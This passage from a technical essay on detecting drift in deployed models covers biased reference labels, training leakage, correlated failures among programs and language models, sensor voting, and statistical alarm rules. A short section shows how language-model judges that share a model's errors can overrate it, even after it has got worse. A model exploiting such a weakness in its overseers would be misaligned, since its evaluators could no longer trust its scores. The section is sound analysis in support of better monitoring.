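These problems are especially serious when nobody is monitoring the system carefully. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Developers who lack true outcomes may use substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results, or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time.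 For example, a change in billing rules could alter the gap between the system's predictions and the billing codes even if patients' health stayed the same.

### Labels from clinicians who have seen the prediction

When clinicians see the model's answer before giving their own, the bias usually runs the other way and makes the model look too accurate. Suppose they copy the model's answer in a fraction *h* of cases and judge the rest independently. If they would agree with the model in a fraction *A* of independently judged cases, the model's apparent accuracy is

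$$h + (1-h)A.$$

In the earlier example, an expert with a 5% error rate agreed with a model 86% of the time when its accuracy was 90%, and 77% of the time when its accuracy was 80%. If clinicians copy half of the model's answers, those figures become 93% and 88.5%, so a 10-point fall in accuracy appears as a 4.5-point fall. If they trust the model more over time and are copying 70% of its answers when its accuracy reaches 80%, its apparent accuracy stays at 93%.

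A prediction can also affect who gets a label. A hospital that scans only the patients the model flags may never learn about the cases the model missed, just as a bank may never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### Remedies and their ethical limits

The most direct way to measure the risk without the effect of the model's warnings is to calculate every prediction but hide a random share from staff. Patients whose predictions are hidden still receive the usual care. If the hospital withheld the warning for 200 of the 1,000 patients, about 60 would have the complication, and the standard error of the estimated risk would be about 3 percentage points. But if a warning leads to treatment that halves the risk, about 30 of those complications could have been prevented. Withholding only 50 warnings would reduce the number of preventable complications to about 7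 or 8, but would double the standard error.

Withholding predictions is hard to justify once trials have shown that acting on them helps patients. It is easier to defend when the benefit is uncertain, though it still needs approval from an ethics committee. A hospital can also run the model silently before launch or introduce it in randomly chosen wards first. Both methods avoid taking an established warning away from patients, but neither produces new evidence once every ward uses the model.

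Blinded labels carry less risk for patients. A clinician who has not seen the predictions reviews a random sample of cases, using records with the predictions and any notes about them removed. The reviewer needs a way to alert the treating team if a patient needs urgent care. Blinding keeps the prediction from influencing the label, but it cannot recover an outcome that treatment prevented. The treatment may also reveal to the reviewer that the model issued a warning.

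Causal adjustment estimates what would have happened without the treatment. If a trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, dividing the 150 observed complications by 0.5 gives an estimate of 300 without treatment. But if the true reduction among these patients is only 40%, the correct number is 250, so an error in the assumed effect becomes an error in the reference.

Looking only at untreated patients is not enough. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients have a 40% risk and half have a 20% risk, and doctors correctly treat the sicker half. Treatment reduces the sicker patients' risk to 20%, so 100 patients in each half have the complication. The treatment looks useless, and the rate among untreated patients is 20%, although the average risk without treatment was 30%. Adjustment can correct this only if the records contain the information that guided the doctors' choices, or if some of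 the treatment decisions were random.

### Reference data that enter training

A system can score well on test cases that appeared in its training data because it has memorised them. If a fraction *m* of the test cases has leaked and the system gets all of these right, its apparent accuracy is

$$m + (1-m)a,$$

where *a* is its accuracy on new cases. Suppose *a* falls from 70% to 60% over several rounds of retraining, while the leaked share grows from zero to 25%. The score remains at exactly 70%.

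Leakage can occur without exact copies. Gupta and colleagues found that HealDA's large-scale errors were clearly smaller in 2021, which was part of its training data, than in 2022, which was not. They suggest the network had memorised some of the large weather patterns, since twenty years contain only about 7,300 days.

Testing on dates after the training period helps. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 partly because many AI models had trained on data up to 2022. But later dates don't remove errors that persist from year to year. FuXiWeather2 learned partly from weather stations and balloons, so it could have learned a station's permanent error and reproduced it in the test year. Withholding some stations from training entirely would reveal this.

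Observations that a real-time forecaster would not yet have can also leak into a test. ERA5's analyses for midnight and noon UTC use observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for its 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. analyses. In the HealDA tests, AI forecasts that started from the midnight and noon analyses were about 3 to 6 hours ahead in lead time.

For a language model, developers should keep the test questions private, search the training data for copies, translations and close paraphrases, and add new questions regularly. If accuracy is much higher on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones may have leaked. Consecutive versions of the test should share some questions, so that a change in difficulty does not look like drift.

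### A checklist for tracing where a reference came from

1. **What was the original measurement or judgement?** Trace some values back to the raw files, because a label can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues discovered that HealDA inputs described as satellite temperature and humidity were actually values from a background forecast.
2. **Which models have processed it since?** Include models that fill gaps, convert units or reject suspicious values. A filter that discards observations far from a forecast can remove the best evidence that the forecast is wrong.
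3. **Had the people who produced it seen the system's output?** Look for indirect clues too, such as a highlighted area on a scan or a treatment that follows only from a warning.
4. **Could the system have changed the outcome or the chance that someone recorded it?** If so, record who saw each prediction and what they did next.
5. **Has any of it entered training, tuning or the choice between versions?** Check for near copies, other data from the same instruments, and information that would not have been available at the time.
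6. **Does the reference move when the system's output moves?** Add a known error to a copy of the output and rerun the steps that produce the reference. If an error of 1 unit moves the reference by 0.3, the reference takes on 30% of the system's error. When people or outcomes are involved, compare cases with and without a visible prediction instead.
7. **What has changed since the last check?** Repeat the check after any change to the system or the reference. If a weather centre began using an AI model for its background forecasts, for example, its analysis would no longer be an independent reference for that model.

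## Design cross-checks that do not fail together

A cross-check compares two or more sources that estimate the same quantity. It is useful when no single source is good enough to be the reference, or when the reference is available only occasionally. But a comparison cannot reveal an error that all the sources share, so their errors need different causes. Having separate people or companies build the sources does not guarantee this, as software engineers found in the 1980s.

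### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*N-version programming* is a method of making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that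 the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia and one from California failed on 325 of the same inputs, although their individual failure rates implied an overlap of about two.

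Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but computer rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of them. Instead, both fail on 0.1%, ten times as often.

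### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their main objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the experiment measured a casual classroom exercise, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the task was too small for the programs to differ much. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

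Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had counted faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated often caused failures on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specification, which was 64 pages long and described algorithms in detail, gave the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

Their best evidence came from a larger NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, co-wrote the published paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Better development methods might still reduce the overlap in failures, but at the time of the reply nobody had shown this in a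 controlled experiment.

Voting did help in the original experiment. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

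Wrongly assuming that two versions of a program fail independently could be dangerous in aviation, where critical systems may have to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers cannot test two versions long enough to measure how often they fail together.

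### The same task with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 language models to produce programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

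Individually, the agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but they benefited less from voting. The agents' average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three, while the students' average fell from about 700 to about 40. However, 68% of the possible groups of three agent-written programs had no failures, so the average of 131 comes entirely from the other 32%.

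Using a different programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Only 429 inputs caused multiple failures in the experiment, so the three sets must have been nearly the same. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had not attributed the common faults they found to the specification, but any specification that all the programmers use is a possible common cause.

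Using different models helped more in a broader test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to 12 language models. A vote among five programs from different models raised the average share of completely correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

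### The effective number of sources

For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra sources. Suppose *N* sources have errors with the same variance *σ²*, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right].$$

Independent sources would have an error variance of *σ²* divided by their number. The average is therefore as precise as one from

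$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. As *N* grows, this effective number approaches 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 30 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

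Voting has a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model true-or-false questions by giving each source a hidden score, part of which is common to all sources, and counting an answer as wrong when the score falls below a threshold. If each source has accuracy *α* and the scores have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an unlimited number of sources is

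$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For sources that are 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.5, the error rate cannot fall below about 12%.

The effective number can be misleading for drift. A correlation leaves out each source's average error, so a constant offset does not affect it. The correlation can also change over time. The three sensors on the wall had unrelated errors at week 0, which would have given an effective number of three, but then they began to age in the same way. A correlation measured before the drift would not have predicted this.

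### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, against 13% by chance.

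Models agreed more often if they had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size. But in the comparison of 71 models, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

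Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026) tested whether voting among models could overcome shared errors. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

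The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%, so it would have been a good choice for someone who did not know which model was best. The paper's conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the models collectively had the knowledge but voting failed to recover it, because 15 independent random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer about 98.7% of the time.

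Numerical estimates give a more direct measure of shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so an answer ten times too large had an error of 1. Across questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers were therefore worth 1.10 independent answers if they came from one model, and 1.65 if they came from different models.

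Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7%. When groups of five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread between their answers fell by 93%, but the error common to all of the model's answers hardly changed. Agreement can also rise without a matching rise in accuracy when developers use votes as a training signal.

These models were fairly small, and the researchers did not let them reason at length. The correlations also don't establish the cause. Models may learn the same misconception from similar text, but a confusing question or a wrong answer key can also make them appear to share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong reference answer, and removing these changed the average errors only slightly. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions depended on a document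 the models did not have.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to score another's answers. Without a reliable answer key, the judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it scores answers 70 correctly. Both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15 questions they both get wrong, the model's score is 65 + 9 = 74. If they do so on 90% of them, the score is 78.5.

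The same judge underrates a model that is better than itself. If a model answers 90 questions correctly but the judge agrees with only 76 of those answers, the other 14 count as errors. When Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the answer key, the judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Such a judge can also give a model a higher score after it has become worse. In the example, the model was right and the judge was wrong on five questions. If an update makes the model give the judge's wrong answers to those five, its accuracy falls from 70% to 65% while its score rises from 74% to 79%.

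Giving the judge a trustworthy reference answer reduces this problem. Manrique and colleagues had two judge models score written answers about Colombian law using reference answers written by an expert. Legal experts also scored a sample of the answers without knowing which model had written them, and their ranking of the models closely matched the judges' ranking. But a judge can rank models correctly and still give inaccurate scores. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to calibrate the scores separately for each combination of judge and model.

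### When a vote rejects the correct source

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, two of the sensors had become stuck in flight at almost the same angle. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without following the recommended procedure, and water inside the sensors had frozen.

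The flight control computers rejected a sensor if its value differed too much from the other two. The two stuck sensors agreed with each other, so the computers rejected the third, which was the only one working correctly. The automatic protection against stalling therefore did not work when the crew slowed the aircraft to test it, although a stall warning did sound. The BEA also cited the crew's decision to improvise the test at low altitude as a cause of the accident.

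Adding more sensors of the same kind would not reliably prevent such a failure, because the same water could block them all. A better cross-check would use different physics. For example, a computer could estimate the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed, weight and acceleration, then compare that estimate with the sensors' values.

When sources disagree, stopping can also be safer than choosing between them. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that did this. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On the railway around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turned red if two control programs disagreed. This approach requires a safe fallback, and it still misses errors that both programs share. For a learned system, the fallback could be to withhold the estimate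 or request a reference measurement.

### Triple collocation

*Triple collocation* estimates the error variance of each of three sources when the true value is unknown. The meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 to compare measurements of wind over the sea. It is attractive for monitoring because it seems to identify the worst source without a perfect reference.

Suppose three sources have readings *x*, *y* and *z*, which equal the truth plus errors *a*, *b* and *c*. The errors average zero, and the sources all use the same scale. The truth cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, so

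$$(x-y)(x-z) = (a-b)(a-c) = a^2 - ac - ab + bc.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the last three terms average zero over many cases, leaving

$$\operatorname{var}(a) = E[(x-y)(x-z)].$$

Here *E* means the average. Swapping the letters gives the error variances of the other two sources.

The method fails if two sources share an error. Suppose the errors in *x* and *y* each have a separate part with variance 1 and a common part with variance 4, while the error in *z* is independent and has variance 1. The errors in *x* and *y* then each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4.

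| Source | True error variance | Calculation | Reported error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 5 | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| *y* | 5 | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| *z* | 1 | 1 + 4 | 5 |

Triple collocation therefore ranks the best source as the worst, for the same reason that the A320's computers rejected the working sensor. Collecting more data would make the figures more precise without correcting them.

Slow drift has the same effect. If *x* and *y* drift together from 0 to 3 units during the comparison, the average square of their shared error is 3. If each of the three sources also has a separate error variance of 1, the method gives 1 for *x*, 1 for *y* and 4 for *z*.

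A fourth source may not solve the problem. Suppose *w* is another independent source with an error variance of 1. The differences between *x* and *y*, and between *z* and *w*, then both have a variance of 2, while every other difference has a variance of 6. These variances would be the same if *x* and *y* were the good sources and *z* and *w* shared the large error. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the comparison, such as a recent calibration of one source against a standard.

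### Weigh diversity against accuracy

A source with different errors may also be less accurate, and averaging it with a better source can make the result worse. Suppose the better source has a typical error of 1 unit and the weaker one has a typical error of *s*. The variance of their equal average is

$$\frac{1+s^2+2\rho s}{4}.$$

If the better of two sources has a typical error of 1 unit and the weaker has a typical error of $s$ units, with correlation $\rho$ between their errors, an equal-weight average is more accurate than the better source alone only when $s^2 + 2\rho s$ is less than 3. If the errors are independent, the weaker source therefore improves the average as long as its typical error is less than 1.73 units. The limit falls to 1.30 units at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 units at 0.9. Giving the weaker source less weight can help, but choosing the weight requires knowing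 the size of the errors and their correlation.

Experiments with language models also show that accuracy matters. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Nearly all did better than the average of their members' single-model teams, but none did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. However, the paper also reports that a mixture of five models of similar size gave better estimates than any of its members.

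Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is best when the models' errors are independent, but not necessarily when the errors are correlated. On two sets of questions and one set of film reviews, a method that also considered correlations between errors did better than choosing the most accurate models. Adding sources that make different errors can therefore improve a combined answer, but usually only if those sources are reasonably accurate.

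Diversity matters more when the aim is to detect drift. A fourth sensor of the same make as the three on the wall would not help if it aged in the same way, but a different kind of instrument could, even if it were three times as noisy. If its errors are independent from day to day and have a mean of zero, averaging 36 daily comparisons reduces the noise in the gap to about half a unit, small enough to reveal a 3-unit error shared by the wall sensors. The instrument may not help if it has an unknown drift of its own.

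### Design steps

Begin by listing everything that could make several sources fail at once. Five common causes deserve particular attention.

| Common cause | Example of a shared failure | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two models learn the same wrong labels | A model trained on separately collected labels |
| Model family | Two versions of a model have the same weakness | A direct measurement or a different method |
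| Power and surroundings | One power cut or leak affects every instrument | An instrument with its own supply, in a separate enclosure |
| People | One technician makes the same mistake with every sensor | A separately trained technician who uses different calibration equipment |
| Physics | Every light-scattering sensor reads low in dust | A filter that a laboratory weighs |

Then design and test the cross-check as follows.

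1. Choose sources that differ in the causes most likely to produce a harmful error. A different brand name or programming language may change very little, so check the components, training data and specification. Any part that must stay the same for every source needs its own test.

2. Measure how often the sources fail together on cases with known answers. Nogueira and colleagues compare the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance. If two systems each fail on 10 of 100 cases, the expected overlap is 10 × 10 / 100 = 1, so an overlap of 6 is strong evidence that their failures are related. Include enough difficult cases, since two systems that rarely fail provide little evidence about whether they fail together.

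3. For numerical estimates, calculate the correlation between the sources' gaps from the reference, but allow for the reference's own error. That error appears in every gap and makes unrelated sources look correlated. If two sources and the reference all have independent errors with variance 1, the correlation between the two gaps is 0.5, although the correlation between the sources' errors is zero. A contaminated reference can distort the result in the opposite direction by hiding an error that the sources share with it.

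4. Decide what will happen when the sources disagree. Rejecting the minority is reasonable only if there is good evidence that the majority will not fail together. Otherwise, the disagreement should lead to a safe fallback or an independent measurement. Keep the rejected readings, because they may turn out to be the correct ones.

5. Test the cross-check with artificial errors, as in the audit of the internal checks, but add them to groups of sources as well as to one at a time. For each common cause, give every source that depends on it the same error, or freeze their values. Record which source the check blames. For the sensors on the wall, add 3 units to the stored readings of all three and leave the filter sampler's results unchanged. A simple majority vote would reject the sampler, which is the only correct source, so it would fail this test.

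## Measure the gap and set an alarm for a slow trend

Each comparison with a reference gives one gap, and a single gap is mostly noise. Whoever runs the check must decide how many gaps to collect and which pattern in them should raise an alarm. A more sensitive check finds drift sooner but also gives more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm late detection and false alarms would each do.

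### How many reference measurements to take

Suppose gaps vary from case to case with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the smallest change in their average worth detecting is *δ*. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the standard formula for the number of independent measurements:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

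Here *α* is the chance of a false alarm, *β* is the chance of missing a change of size *δ*, and the two *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a test that looks for changes in both directions with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the first value is 1.96. An 80% chance of detecting the change adds 0.84. The sum is 2.80 and its square is 7.84, so

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

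Detecting a change of half a standard deviation takes about 32 pairs of estimates and reference measurements, and detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 784. These figures assume that the past level of the gap is known exactly. If it is estimated from a sample of the same size, both samples must be twice as large.

For a classifier, each answer is either right or wrong, and the spread depends on the accuracy itself. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes

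$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10} + 0.84\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 315$$

labelled cases. If the 90% also has to be estimated from new labels, each period needs about 680. An operator who cares only about a fall can use a one-sided test, which reduces the first figure to about 250.

These formulas describe a change that has already happened, whereas slow drift keeps growing while the measurements come in. Suppose the gap starts from a known baseline and grows by *b* each week, and each weekly gap has noise of standard deviation *σ*. A straight line fitted to *T* weeks of gaps has a slope with a variance of about 3*σ*²/*T*³, so the same test needs about

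$$T \approx \left(23.5\,\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

weeks. With noise of 1 unit and drift of 0.05 a week, that is 21 weeks. If the starting level is unknown, the 23.5 becomes 94 and the wait grows to 34 weeks, so it pays to measure the baseline well before the system goes into use. Because of the cube root, taking four times as many measurements each week shortens the wait by only 37%.

### Correct many estimates with a few measurements

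Most learned systems produce far more estimates than anyone can check. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The method takes the average of all the system's estimates and subtracts the average gap on the few cases that have a reference measurement:

$$\text{corrected average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i).$$

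Here *f* is the system's estimate and *y* is the reference value. There are *N* cases without a reference and *n* cases with one. The variance of the result is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n},$$

where the first variance is that of the estimates and the second is that of the gaps. An average of the reference measurements alone has a variance of $\sigma_y^2/n$. When *N* is very large, the system's estimates therefore save labels if the gaps vary less than the true values do. A constant error in the system does no harm, because it moves every gap equally and leaves their spread unchanged.

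Suppose a city has 2,000 daily averages from low-cost sensors and filter measurements for another 50 days, all chosen at random. The 2,000 estimates average 12.0 micrograms per cubic metre, and the sensors read 1.5 too high on average on the filter days, so the corrected average is 10.5. If the estimates and the true values each have a standard deviation of 5, and the gaps between them have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is √(25/2000 + 4/50), or 0.30. The filters alone would give 0.71, and it would take about 270 filter measurements to reach 0.30 without the sensors. But if the gaps had a standard deviation of 6, noise in the correction would raise the standard error to 0.86, which is worse than using the filters alone.

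Survey statisticians have used this estimator since the 1970s under the name *generalized difference estimator*, as *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) points out. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the system's estimates by a weight, so that poor estimates count for less. With the best weight and plenty of unlabelled cases, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between estimates and true values, so an *R*² of 0.5 halves the number.

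The savings vary widely in practice. The table gives the number of labels needed to detect a chosen effect. Its first four rows come from Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments and its last three from Chen and colleagues'.

| Quantity | Labels alone | With predictions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between protein structure and chemical modification | 799 | 316 | 60% |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 449 | 189 | 58% |
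| Deforestation in the Amazon | 35 | 21 | 40% |
| Health insurance | 6,653 | 5,569 | 16% |
| Mix of two pancreatic cell types | 785 | 306 | 61% |
| Average blood pressure | 187 | 142 | 24% |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 1,334 | 1,296 | 3% |

The pancreas model had an *R*² of 0.98, but only 500 unlabelled cells were available, which limited the saving in labels. In the melanoma test, the image model ranked cases well, giving a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless image 83% of the time. But it saved almost no labels, because only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma and the *R*² was below 0.05.

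Small samples create another difficulty. *PPI++* promises confidence intervals that "always improve" on those from labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only as the number of labels becomes large. The same few labels have to establish both the average and the best weight, and mistakes in the weight add noise. For normally distributed data, the method beats labels alone only if the correlation between estimates and true values exceeds

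$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

With 20 labels, the correlation must exceed 0.24. Using the same labels for both purposes also tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other avoids this, but raises the required correlation to 0.35.

When a system may drift, the labelled cases must come from the same period as the unlabelled ones and have the same mix. If an operator measures the average gap in January and keeps subtracting that value until December, the corrected average still includes all the drift since January.

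The method also makes the estimate of the average true value more precise, but not the estimate of the average gap. The gap serves only as the correction, and its estimate still depends entirely on the labelled cases. To use unlabelled cases to track the system's error, an operator needs a second predictor that estimates how wrong the system is on each case. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the example of an automatic rater that scores a language model's answers, with a small number of expert ratings to correct it. The rater may share the model's mistakes, as in the earlier examples of language models as judges. The expert ratings remove the resulting bias from the average, so a poor rater only reduces the number of labels saved.

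### Why a weekly significance test gives too many alarms

The sample-size formulas assume one test on a date chosen in advance. Operators want to test every week, and a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm produces one every 20 weeks on average.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated a common version of this mistake. They drew sequences of 100 values from an unchanging distribution. After each value from the 20th to the 100th, they tested the average of all the values so far. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 23% of the sequences produced at least one. The figure would have been 98.4% if the 81 tests had used separate data.

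The *false-alarm interval*, the average time between alarms when nothing has drifted, is a better measure for a check that runs indefinitely. Ackerman and colleagues warn that developers often test detectors on short sequences, where one false alarm per 100 observations looks acceptable. At that rate, a system that handles 1,000 cases a day would raise about ten false alarms daily.

### Three alarm rules

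Let $g_t$ be the gap in week *t* after subtracting a fixed baseline. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, which raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds, say, three standard deviations, regardless of the gaps in earlier weeks.

An *exponentially weighted average* keeps some memory:

$$z_t = r g_t + (1-r) z_{t-1}.$$

If *r* is 0.1, the latest week has a weight of 10%, the one before 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. After many weeks, the standard deviation of the average is $\sigma\sqrt{r/(2-r)}$, or 0.23*σ* here, compared with *σ* for a single gap, so the alarm limit can be much lower. A smaller *r* reduces the noise further but makes the average lag further behind the drift.

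The third rule, the *cumulative sum*, adds up the gaps and subtracts a fixed allowance *k* each week:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - k).$$

The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a level *h*. Without drift, the allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero. Once the average gap exceeds *k*, the sum grows week after week, even if no single gap looks unusual. Operators usually set *k* to half the size of the error they most want to detect. Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work that used such charts to track medical AI.

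All three rules as written detect only upward drift. To detect downward drift as well, the operator runs a second copy of the chosen rule with the sign of the gap reversed, which roughly halves the time between false alarms.

### A worked alarm for the air sensors

Suppose the owner of the three sensors on the wall can now run the filter sampler one day a week. Each weekly gap has noise with a standard deviation of 1 microgram per cubic metre, and the sensors drift upward by 0.05 a week, half as fast as in the first example. The average gap in week *t* is then 0.05*t*, and it reaches the misleading level of 3 units in week 60.

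A fair comparison gives each rule the same false-alarm interval. For a threshold of 3, a normally distributed gap has a 0.135% chance of crossing when there is no drift, so the interval is 1/0.00135, or about 740 weeks. For a cumulative sum with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8, a standard approximation for noise of 1 unit is

$$\frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

Here 2*kb* = 0.5 × 9.166 = 4.583, so the result is (97.8 − 4.6 − 1)/0.125, again about 740 weeks. A weighted average with *r* = 0.1 and a limit of 0.62 has about the same interval.

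The table shows what happens as the sensors drift. The columns for the weighted average and the cumulative sum leave out the noise.

| Week | Average gap | Chance that this week's gap exceeds 3 | Chance of a threshold alarm so far | Weighted average (limit 0.62) | Cumulative sum (limit 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 3% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1.2% | 8% | 0.39 | 2.75 |
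| 20 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 16% | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 3.2% | 23% | 0.74 | 8.55 |
| 31 | 1.55 | 7.4% | 50% | 1.12 | 17.55 |

The cumulative sum stays at zero until week 5, when the average gap equals the allowance. It then gains 0.05 in week 6, 0.10 in week 7, and so on. After *j* such weeks it has reached

$$0.05(1 + 2 + \dots + j) = 0.025\,j(j+1),$$

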